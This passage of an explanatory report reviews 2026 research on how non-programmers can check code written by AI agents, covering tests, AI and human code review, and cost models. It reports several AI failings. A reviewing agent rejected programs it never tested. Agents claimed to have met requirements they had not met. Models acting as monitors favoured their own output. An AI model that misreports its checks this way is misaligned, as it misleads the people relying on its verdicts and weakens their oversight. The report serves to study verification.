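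| Detailed request with technical instructions | 96 (45.7%) |

Adding the words "ready for production" more than halved the rate. According to the researchers, this is because the words make robustness part of what counts as finished. Flaws that came from unstated security rules returned in 24.2% of baseline runs but only 6.1% of runs with the added words. So an owner who can't name any security rules can still get the agent to apply many of them. The hardened harness had a similar effect, probably because it gave the agent security checks to go through on every job.

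The detailed request did the most harm. After reading the records of the runs, the researchers concluded that technical instructions made agents follow the request more literally and use less of their own judgement about security. They advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand.

Telling the agent to review its changes prevented the flaw in only four more runs out of 210, which could easily be chance. People's own generic checks also failed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The researchers who tested the review request still recommend asking for a review before publication, but a much more specific one that covers postponed tasks, logins and permissions, input handling, and passwords or keys. They did not measure whether this more specific request helps.

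The strongest model did no better than the middle one. It repeated slightly fewer flaws caused by putting working code ahead of security, but slightly more caused by missing knowledge. The middle model did do better than the weakest, so an owner has reason to avoid the cheapest model but can't count on the most expensive one to be safer than a mid-priced one.

The researchers chose cases in which an agent had already gone wrong once, so the 25.7% is not a rate for ordinary requests. They also looked only for the original flaw, so a set-up that prevented it may have introduced another. No set-up prevented every flaw. If an application has six places where such a flaw could arise, each with an independent 11% chance, the chance of at least one flaw is about 50%, compared with 83% at the baseline rate.

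### Writing the rules down first

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether writing down requirements before asking for code helps. Seventy-two people who had taken courses on software requirements each built a small Python function with ChatGPT-4o. One task was to suggest meeting times, and the other was to check whether a set of resources could meet a set of requests.

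A third of the participants started straight away. Another third first filled in a simple form that asked for the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria (what should happen in a given situation). The rest filled in a longer form that also asked for rules that must always hold, things the function must never do, unusual cases, and how to choose between equally valid results. Participants then predicted how their code would do on 33 hidden tests.

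| Preparation | Average number of tests failed | Predicted minus actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | +23 points |
| Simple form | 19.7 | +6 points |
| Longer form | 11.4 | −22 points |

The longer form cut failures by 47% and the simple form by only 9%. The average calibration error was as large with the longer form as with no form, but it changed from undue trust to undue doubt, which is safer but takes more time. Onagh and Nayebi nevertheless credit the longer form with improving calibration. The averages don't show whether anyone became better at telling good code from bad.

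The experiment compared two kinds of form and didn't isolate the effect of acceptance criteria, since the longer form, as printed in the paper, had no separate field for them. The small effect of the simple form therefore doesn't mean that the criteria are useless. Their content probably matters more than their format. "Given a free slot, when a customer books it, then she gets a confirmation" describes something that almost any booking site will do. The owner would gain more from writing that no slot may have two bookings, that no customer may see another's phone number, and that an overhaul can't start an hour before closing time.

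These rules are detailed, yet detail made things worse in the replay experiment. The kind of detail may explain the difference. The owner knows what the site must and must not do, and her rules cover that and leave the agent to decide how to build it.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The hidden tests favoured the longer form because they covered the same kinds of rule it asked about. The groups differed very clearly in a plain comparison, but the difference was not significant once the analysis adjusted for the task and corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants also had training that most vibe coders lack, yet only one of the 72 passed every test.

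Written rules also have to reach the agent. The prompts of people who used the longer form included only 60% of what they had written on it, so an owner should paste in the whole list.

*SpecFirst* (2026) found a smaller gain when agents worked from a specification of the program's behaviour written before any coding. Average test pass rates rose by 7% to 21%, depending on the model. But the agents were re-creating existing programs, so there was a right answer to describe, whereas much of what the shop owner wants is known only to her.

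### Turning a rule into a test that can fail

A written rule is also the starting point for a test. The owner states the rule, chooses an input for which correct and faulty code would give different results, and writes down the result she expects before she tries it. For the privacy of bookings, that works as follows:

1. **Rule.** A customer can open only her own bookings.
2. **Input.** The owner creates two customer accounts, Maria and Tom. She makes a booking as Maria and copies the web address of its page. Then she logs in as Tom in a different browser and pastes in the address.
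3. **Prediction.** Tom gets a refusal and sees nothing about Maria's booking.

If Maria's name appears, the site is faulty. The owner should also confirm that Maria can still open the page, because a site that blocks everyone would pass Tom's test.

The choice of input matters most. The same site can pass one test of a rule and fail another:

| Rule | Test that reveals little | Test that can expose the fault | Expected result |
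|---|---|---|---|
| Customers see only their own bookings | The owner opens a booking | Tom opens Maria's booking | Refusal |
| A cancelled booking frees its slot | Maria cancels and reads the confirmation | Maria cancels, then Tom tries to book the slot | Tom gets the slot |
| An overhaul at 10:00 keeps the only mechanic busy until 16:00 | Maria books an overhaul on an empty day | Maria books it, then Tom looks for a repair at 11:00 | No slot at 11:00 |

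Writing down the prediction gives the owner a definite record to compare with the result. This might have prevented some of the misreadings in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, though they did not test it.

A test is worth little if it would pass whatever the code did. A programmer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) says a test "should fail if you revert the implementation". The owner can apply this rule by asking the agent for a private copy of the site, with invented customers and without the permission check. If Tom still can't open Maria's booking on that copy, the owner's test doesn't detect the missing check.

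A delegator should repeat her tests after every change, or have the agent automate them, because agents can break an old rule while adding something new. In the multi-stage experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents sometimes failed a stage even though their own tests covered every requirement. In 62% of those cases, the agent had missed an error from an earlier stage. When agents noticed an earlier error, they repaired it in 34 of 50 stages, so it is worth telling the agent about any old test that now fails.

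The owner should choose the inputs and expected results herself, since an agent's own tests are weak evidence. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write tests from specifications and ran them on deliberately faulty versions of the programs. Clearer specifications led to more valid tests, but the tests still caught few of the faults. The owner also cannot rely on her own judgement of the agent's tests, since even the programmers Kaufman and Murali studied were much less accurate at judging incorrect assertions than correct ones.

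*Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) found tests in 52.8% of 335 public projects that described themselves as vibe-coded, compared with around 90% of popular projects. The share among vibe-coded projects rose from 42.9% in 2025 to 72.2% in late 2026. But a project can contain many tests and still lack one that checks whether one user can open another user's booking.

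The best evidence for having delegators design their own tests is indirect. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues usually recognised a defect once they had produced evidence of it. However, they all knew some Python, and those whose tests revealed a defect may have been more skilled than the rest. Designing such tests is therefore a reasonable recommendation for people who can't program, but its benefit to them hasn't been measured.

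Even a well-chosen test checks only one way to reach the data. If Tom can't open the booking page, he may still be able to open Maria's invoice, or a stranger may be able to bypass the pages and read the database directly, as was possible on Moltbook. Faults that depend on timing are even harder to test for. If two people try to click the same slot at once and only one gets it, the site may handle simultaneous bookings correctly, or the clicks may have been a fraction of a second too far apart to trigger the fault.

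### Scanners built into application builders

Some app-building services include an automatic security scanner. No published study seems to measure how many flaws these built-in scanners catch, or whether owners who have them publish safer sites. The closest evidence is Andročec's test of separate scanners, none of which found the worst flaw.

Scanners are better suited to finding missing access rules than wrong ones. A warning that a database has no access rules would be valuable, but deciding whether existing rules are right requires knowing how the business works. For example, a rule that lets every logged-in customer read every booking would pass a check for missing rules, whether it is a mistake or is intended, as it might be at a club where members share a calendar.

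False alarms are a separate problem for someone who can't read code. In the audit of 200 live applications, further checking confirmed only 56% of the distinct candidate flaws the AI auditors reported. An owner with the unchecked list could ask the agent to fix everything on it, but the agent might then change code that was already right.

The hardened harness in the replay experiment is better evidence that security support inside a tool can help. But it guided the agent while the agent was writing the code, so its success is little evidence of whether scanning the finished application helps.

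### Showing what nobody has tested

A passing check would mislead people less if the tool also showed which requirements remain untested. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should do this and also explain what a passing check establishes, but they did not build or test such a tool.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface for agents that do web research rather than write code. It listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements of each task. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

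The twelve participants found errors faster with the new interface but judged barely more answers correctly (37 of 48, compared with 35 with the old interface). They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old interface.

The way the ticks were produced may explain the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so the screen showed a tick even when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident". A safer design might mark every requirement as untested until a test that can fail has run, but this too is only a suggestion.

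### Simulated users and testing agents

*AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) has agents try out an application before its owner does. The owner describes the intended users, the type of application and the problem it should solve, and one agent writes the code. Four to eight simulated users, each with an invented background, then carry out tasks in a real browser. A testing agent tries to reproduce failures and reruns earlier tests, while another agent compares revisions with what the owner asked for. AppLooper records every finding with the version it concerns, and the owner tries the application before deciding whether to release it.

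The researchers compared AppLooper with a simpler system that used the same model and had one agent to write the code and a separate evaluator to check it against the requirements, but no simulated users or testing agent. Thirty people each had both systems build an application from their own idea. Their average programming experience was 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and only ten had a computing background.

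| | AppLooper | Simpler system |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who preferred its application | 20 | 3 |
| Participants who trusted its application more at release | 16 | 3 |
| Participants who said the agents' messages made them more confident | 19 | 6 |
| Participants who became less inclined to try the application themselves | 10 | 3 |
| Participants who met at least one stall, error or blockage | 11 | 10 |
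| Applications that met the system's own criteria for release | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Applications that their owners judged ready for release | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Median time until the final version | 18.3 hours | 0.9 hours |

The preference for AppLooper's applications is fairly clear. The difference in trust is less certain, because 11 people had no preference and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers divided them between the two systems.

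More importantly, the study shows only that trust was higher, not that it was more accurate. Nobody independently measured the quality of the finished applications, so we can't tell whether people trusted the better ones more. AppLooper may well have produced better applications, in which case some of the extra trust was deserved. But one participant felt "more at ease, since other agents" had helped verify the application, and a person could feel that way even if those agents had checked it badly.

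The owners' release decisions are a reason for caution. They judged 57 of the 60 applications ready, although none had met the system's criteria and the screen listed the unresolved issues. The criteria were strict because any reported issue sent a version back for revision, and some of the issues may have been trivial. The owners did not simply approve everything, either. One asked why a research-news application showed no sample articles. A later check confirmed that the articles had appeared, but the owner still sent the application back.

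AppLooper also processed about 11 times as much text as the simpler system, so extra computation may explain part of its advantage. A third of its users became less inclined to try the application themselves, so the added checks may have partly replaced the users' own.

### What should not go live on these checks alone

After all these checks, an application can still contain flaws that break a rule nobody thought of, lie outside the pages the owner can visit, or appear only with many users. The experiments in this section didn't measure whether the code would be easy to change later. They also didn't test several checks together, so the reductions can't simply be multiplied.

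The researchers who ran the replay experiment recommend treating vibe-coded applications as prototypes and not casually exposing them to real users. AppLooper's designers excluded medical diagnosis, vehicle control and high-risk financial or legal decisions from their study and replaced real accounts with invented data, so their results offer no support for releasing such applications.

A delegator can reasonably rely on these checks alone when a hidden fault could not seriously harm anyone but the owner. Examples are a private tool for sorting photographs, provided the owner keeps a copy of the originals, and a public page with no logins or stored data. The checks are not enough to justify releasing an application that stores other people's private information or passwords, takes payments, controls equipment, or gives advice that affects someone's health or legal position.

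These checks are not enough for the booking site, because it holds customers' names and phone numbers. The bicycle shop's owner could reasonably use them to develop the site with invented customers, and she could publish a page with her prices and opening hours. Before she collects real customers' details, someone who can judge the site's security should review it.

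## What does independent review add, and when is it worth its cost?

Independent review finds many of the defects that a delegator's own trial misses. In recent tests on real projects, the best AI reviewers caught half to three quarters of known defects, at 12 cents to $3 per change. Expert review costs far more, so it makes most sense where a hidden fault could hurt people other than the delegator.

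### What makes a check independent

A second review adds little if the reviewer overlooks the same things as the author. The shop owner gets a more independent check from someone who didn't build the booking site, knows things the builder didn't, and gains nothing if she publishes it. A security consultant on a fixed fee meets all three conditions. The agent that built the site doesn't meet the first two, and the owner doesn't meet the third, because publishing the site would let her stop answering the phone.

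Agents' work often gets no independent check. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests on GitHub, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Even a careful developer may not notice what she left out of her own instructions to the agent.

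*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four ways an AI reviewer can be independent. The reviewer can work without seeing the conversation that produced the work, review the work only once, have a role that isn't subordinate to the author's, or be a different model.

### What each kind of check can find

The table gives examples from the booking site. They follow from how each check works, not from a trial that compared them.

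| Check | A fault it can find | A fault it may well miss |
|---|---|---|
| An expert reads the code | Nothing stops one customer from opening another's booking | Overhaul slots are too short, and nobody told the expert how long an overhaul takes |
| A second AI model reads the code | The code contradicts the request | The request left out a rule |
| Static analysis: a program searches the code for known patterns without running it | A password written into the code | A missing rule about who may see a booking |
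| Security testing: a person or program attacks the running site | Tom can open Maria's booking | A flaw on a route nobody tried, or code that will be hard to change |
| Staged release: a few customers use the site first | The calendar fails on some phones | Someone copies the customer list without leaving a trace |

A staged release exposes the first customers to any remaining flaw, so a site that holds personal data should have a security review before the release starts.

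Respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* described faults in software that had worked when demonstrated, including outdated packages and a fix that silently turned off the checks on users' input. Only people who had set aside time to read the code caught these faults. Security testing can also find faults that automated scanners miss, as a manual attack did in Andročec's test.

### How much AI reviewers find

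The largest recent test is CRBugBench, which Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. Its public part contains 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects. People had found a bug in every change, half before the project merged it and half afterwards. The AI reviewers saw each change with the bug still in it and did not know it had one.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used a harder task that also measured false alarms. Reviewers had to accept or reject 90 agent-written fixes that had all passed a benchmark's tests, though 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on 174 known defects. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) includes a test of a coding agent on 300 small programs, about half of them buggy.

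| Reviewer | Defects found | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Yang and colleagues) | 72% | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort (Shen and colleagues) | 55% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium effort (Shen and colleagues) | 36% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2, revising its own review (Pereira and colleagues) | 33% | Not measured |
| Coding agent, small programs (*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*) | 100% | 18% |

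These rates come from very different material, so they can't be used to rank the reviewers. The perfect score in the last row is also partly due to the agent's readiness to reject programs. The agent used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews and rejected the program in all 171. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own version and ran only that version, so it never tested the program it rejected.

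The 55% for Claude Opus 5.5 may be too low. An AI model that examined the 55 wrong fixes judged that in 32 of them, the original bug report did not require what the stricter test checked. Opus accepted only one of the six wrong fixes for which the report clearly did require it. On the full set, Shen and colleagues calculate that if 16.7% of incoming changes are wrong, high-effort review lowers the share of wrong changes among those accepted to 8.8%. That is a useful improvement for 12 cents a review, but about one in eleven accepted changes would still be wrong.

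A delegator should read the reviewer's comments as well as its verdict. Across all models and settings, the Claude reviewers accepted wrong fixes 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their comments still described the defect. But useful comments don't show that a review was thorough. Pereira and colleagues found that 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, were useful, yet it detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

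AI reviewers usually look in the right place but often misjudge the code there. In CRBugBench, they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They did better on bugs visible in the change itself than on bugs that required wider knowledge of the project. This is one reason they performed up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code.

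They could also accept claims too readily. In one task, every model accepted a faulty condition because it was presented as working in both a code comment and the description of the change. A delegator may therefore get a better review by giving the reviewer the original request without the author's closing summary, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

They report that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone and 71.9% for the AI alone. The human figure is 50% because they built the benchmark so that half its bugs were ones people had found before merging. The combined figure adds the bugs the AI caught in the other half, which were 64.2% of that half, so it doesn't measure how people and AI perform when they work together.

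Evidence from people actually working with automated reviews is less encouraging. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert reviewers who received AI reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The AI comments had redirected their attention. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company. Developers there acted on many automated comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close.

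### Does a reviewer from the same model share the author's blind spots?

A model reviewing its own work tends to favour it, but a reviewer's capability matters at least as much as whether it is a different model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, a 2026 study of AI monitors, models rated their own earlier output more favourably than identical output attributed to another model. Self-review can still be useful, as Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They had two models solve 116 programming problems, then review and correct their own or each other's solutions without running any code. The table shows how many final solutions passed hidden tests.

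| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 corrected many of its own mistakes, so it could recognize at least some of them. When it reviewed Claude's work, it fixed three solutions and broke 13. GPT-5.5's solutions improved most when Claude reviewed them, but they were still slightly worse than those Claude produced alone at about half the cost. Someone with access to both models would have done better to have Claude write the solutions.

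Song compared reviewers on 30 documents and pieces of code with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the documents and code found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from using a different model. Song could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

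CRBugBench offers little support for mixing models. Pooling three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the detection rate for bugs that people had found before merging from 65.6% to 68.0%, while pooling reviews from three different models raised it to 66.8%. One possible reason, which Song cites, is that when two models both answered a question wrong in one test set, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

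A different model also can't supply a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the shop owner never mentions that an overhaul takes most of a day, a second model may approve the short slots because, like the first, it doesn't know how long an overhaul takes.

### Why human reviewers miss things

People can ask the owner about such requirements, but attention is limited. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents, and about as many said the same of reviewing code they hadn't written. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed engineers twice about six kinds of work. On average, they reported spending less time on every kind except reviewing. An engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said,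 "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI", because they had to check the result line by line and answer for it.

Reviewers may also relax with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period.

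Reviewers may have approved more and commented less because they became habituated, or because the agents improved and there was less to criticize. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they can't rule out the second explanation.

Other evidence suggests that oversight has increased. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for people's pull requests. Both findings can be true, because more pull requests may get a review while each review becomes more superficial.

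To understand why measurements conflict, Agarwal and colleagues used AI to help analyse 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads in which practitioners discuss code review. They concluded that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and on how a team organises the work. These are practitioners' opinions, which the researchers offer as hypotheses to test.

### Choosing between doing, delegating and checking

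*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (March 2026) is a mathematical model of why a sensible worker might not check at all. The worker can do a task herself, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. A delegated task then succeeds with probability

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *k* × *w*

where *a* is the chance that the AI gets it right, *k* is the chance that she catches an AI error, and *w* is the chance that she succeeds when she does the task herself. More effort raises *k*, but each extra bit of effort helps less than the last. Her payoff is the benefit of success, minus the loss from failure, minus the cost of her time.

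In the paper's main example, success is worth 8 to her, failure costs her 6, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and she succeeds 75% of the time. For a worker whose own labour on the task costs 2, those values give:

| Choice | Chance of success | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task herself | 75% | 2.5 |
| Delegate without checking | 65% | 3.1 |
| Delegate and check, if she is good at checking | 80% | 4.1 |

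If she is good at checking, she checks, and both she and her employer gain. If she is poor at it, checking isn't worth her time, so she delegates without checking and the success rate falls from 75% to 65%. She is still better off because she has saved the work, but her employer may not be, since it usually loses more from a failure than she does. The shop owner is in a similar position when customers would bear much of the harm from a leak.

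Overestimating the AI makes this worse in two ways. If she believes the AI succeeds 70% of the time, she expects fewer errors, so checking seems less valuable. Delegating also seems more attractive than it is. For example, for a worker who is poor at checking and whose own labour costs only 1, doing the task herself is worth 3.5 and delegating is worth 3.1, but she thinks delegating is worth 3.8. She therefore delegates a task she should have done herself. Underestimating the AI has the opposite effect, so she does some work by hand that she could profitably have delegated and checked.

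A real improvement in the AI can also lower quality. If its success rate actually rose to 70%, delegating would be the right choice for the same worker, but the task would succeed 70% of the time instead of 75%.

The model is still theoretical, and it assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject good work. The paper shows how to fit it to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician was fully correct on 44.7% of cases. With AI, the clinician was fully correct on 39.5% and took about a third less time. In the model's terms, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. One person's results can't confirm the theory, but they show that the loss it describes can occur.

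### A simple rule for when to check

The following rule is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. A check is worth paying for if

chance of a defect × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

| | Private photo sorter | Booking site with customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious defect | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that an expert catches it | 60% | 60% |
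| Loss avoided | $100 | $20,000 |
| Expected benefit of the check | $12 | $6,000 |
| Cost of the expert | $300 | $1,500 |

Hiring the expert is well worth the money for the booking site, but not for the photo sorter. A $3 AI review of the photo sorter might still be worthwhile if handling false alarms doesn't take too much of the owner's time. The estimated loss for the booking site should include harm to customers as well as to the shop, and account for the chance that nobody ever exploits the flaw.

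The owner doesn't need exact figures, because the expert would still be worth the fee if the chance of a serious defect were only 13%. But she could go wrong by estimating that chance from her own impression. If her test booking went smoothly and she puts the chance at 5%, the expected benefit falls to $600 and she skips the review. The booking would have gone just as smoothly on a site with a serious flaw, so audits of similar applications are a better basis for the estimate than her confidence.

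By the same rule, an expert's review is worth more when it is independent of earlier reviews. Suppose an AI review has already caught half of the serious defects and the agent has fixed them, so the chance that one remains is 25%. If the expert catches 60% of what the AI missed, the expert's review is still worth $3,000. If the expert tends to miss the same flaws as the AI and catches only 20% of the remaining defects, the review is worth $1,000, less than it costs.

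If the owner can't afford a check that is worthwhile under the rule, she can reduce the possible loss instead, for example by publishing the calendar but still taking customers' details by phone.

### Learning how far to trust one's impressions

Delegators often can't check everything, so they have to choose what to check. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which an AI verifier checked a coding agent's steps, and the placement of the checks mattered more than their number. When the verifier checked every step, the agent solved 76.0% of tasks at 2.32 times the usual cost. When it checked only the closing steps, about 4% of the total, the agent solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the usual cost. Checks at regular intervals helped less.

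Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose *Hedwig*, a coding agent that learns when to ask for approval. Of the 21 engineers they first surveyed, 11 preferred to be consulted at key milestones and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Hedwig records what a developer approves, rejects and corrects. It asks more often about similar changes after the developer rejects three changes to one file, and less often after five approvals. The developer can also set fixed rules, such as never editing certain files, which the software enforces regardless of the model's output.

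In a small test with 11 file changes and an invented cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that an AI judge thought needed approval, and about two that the judge thought didn't. Claude Code, given the same preferences in an instruction file, asked about two of the four. With an invented permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

The test measured whether Hedwig matched a developer's preferences, not whether it caught defects. Hedwig learns from approvals, which reflect the developer's impression of a change. If a developer approves five changes with silent defects, Hedwig will rate similar changes as needing less attention.

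Random expert audits could supply the missing information about quality. Nobody seems to have tested them with people who delegate to coding agents, but the procedure is simple. Consider a small agency that accepts 200 jobs a year from agents:

1. The delegator writes down how likely she thinks each job is to be right when she accepts it.
2. She draws 20 accepted jobs at random.
3. An expert examines them without seeing her ratings.
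4. She compares her ratings with what the expert found.

Suppose her confidence averaged 90% and the expert finds defects in six of the 20 jobs. The sample's success rate is 70%, and the true rate is probably between 48% and 85%, so she is overconfident even allowing for the small sample. If she was as confident about the six defective jobs as about the other 14, she should stop using her confidence to decide which jobs need a closer look.

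The jobs have to be chosen at random, because if she sends the expert only the ones she already doubts, she never learns about the ones that fooled her. Even if the expert finds all 20 jobs sound, that result would still be compatible with a defect rate of up to 14%, and the expert may have missed something.

Yu and colleagues suggest related measures for teams, such as rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person, though they did not test these either. A delegator could also enter the expert's findings as rejections in a tool like Hedwig, which would then prompt her more often about the kinds of work she had wrongly approved.
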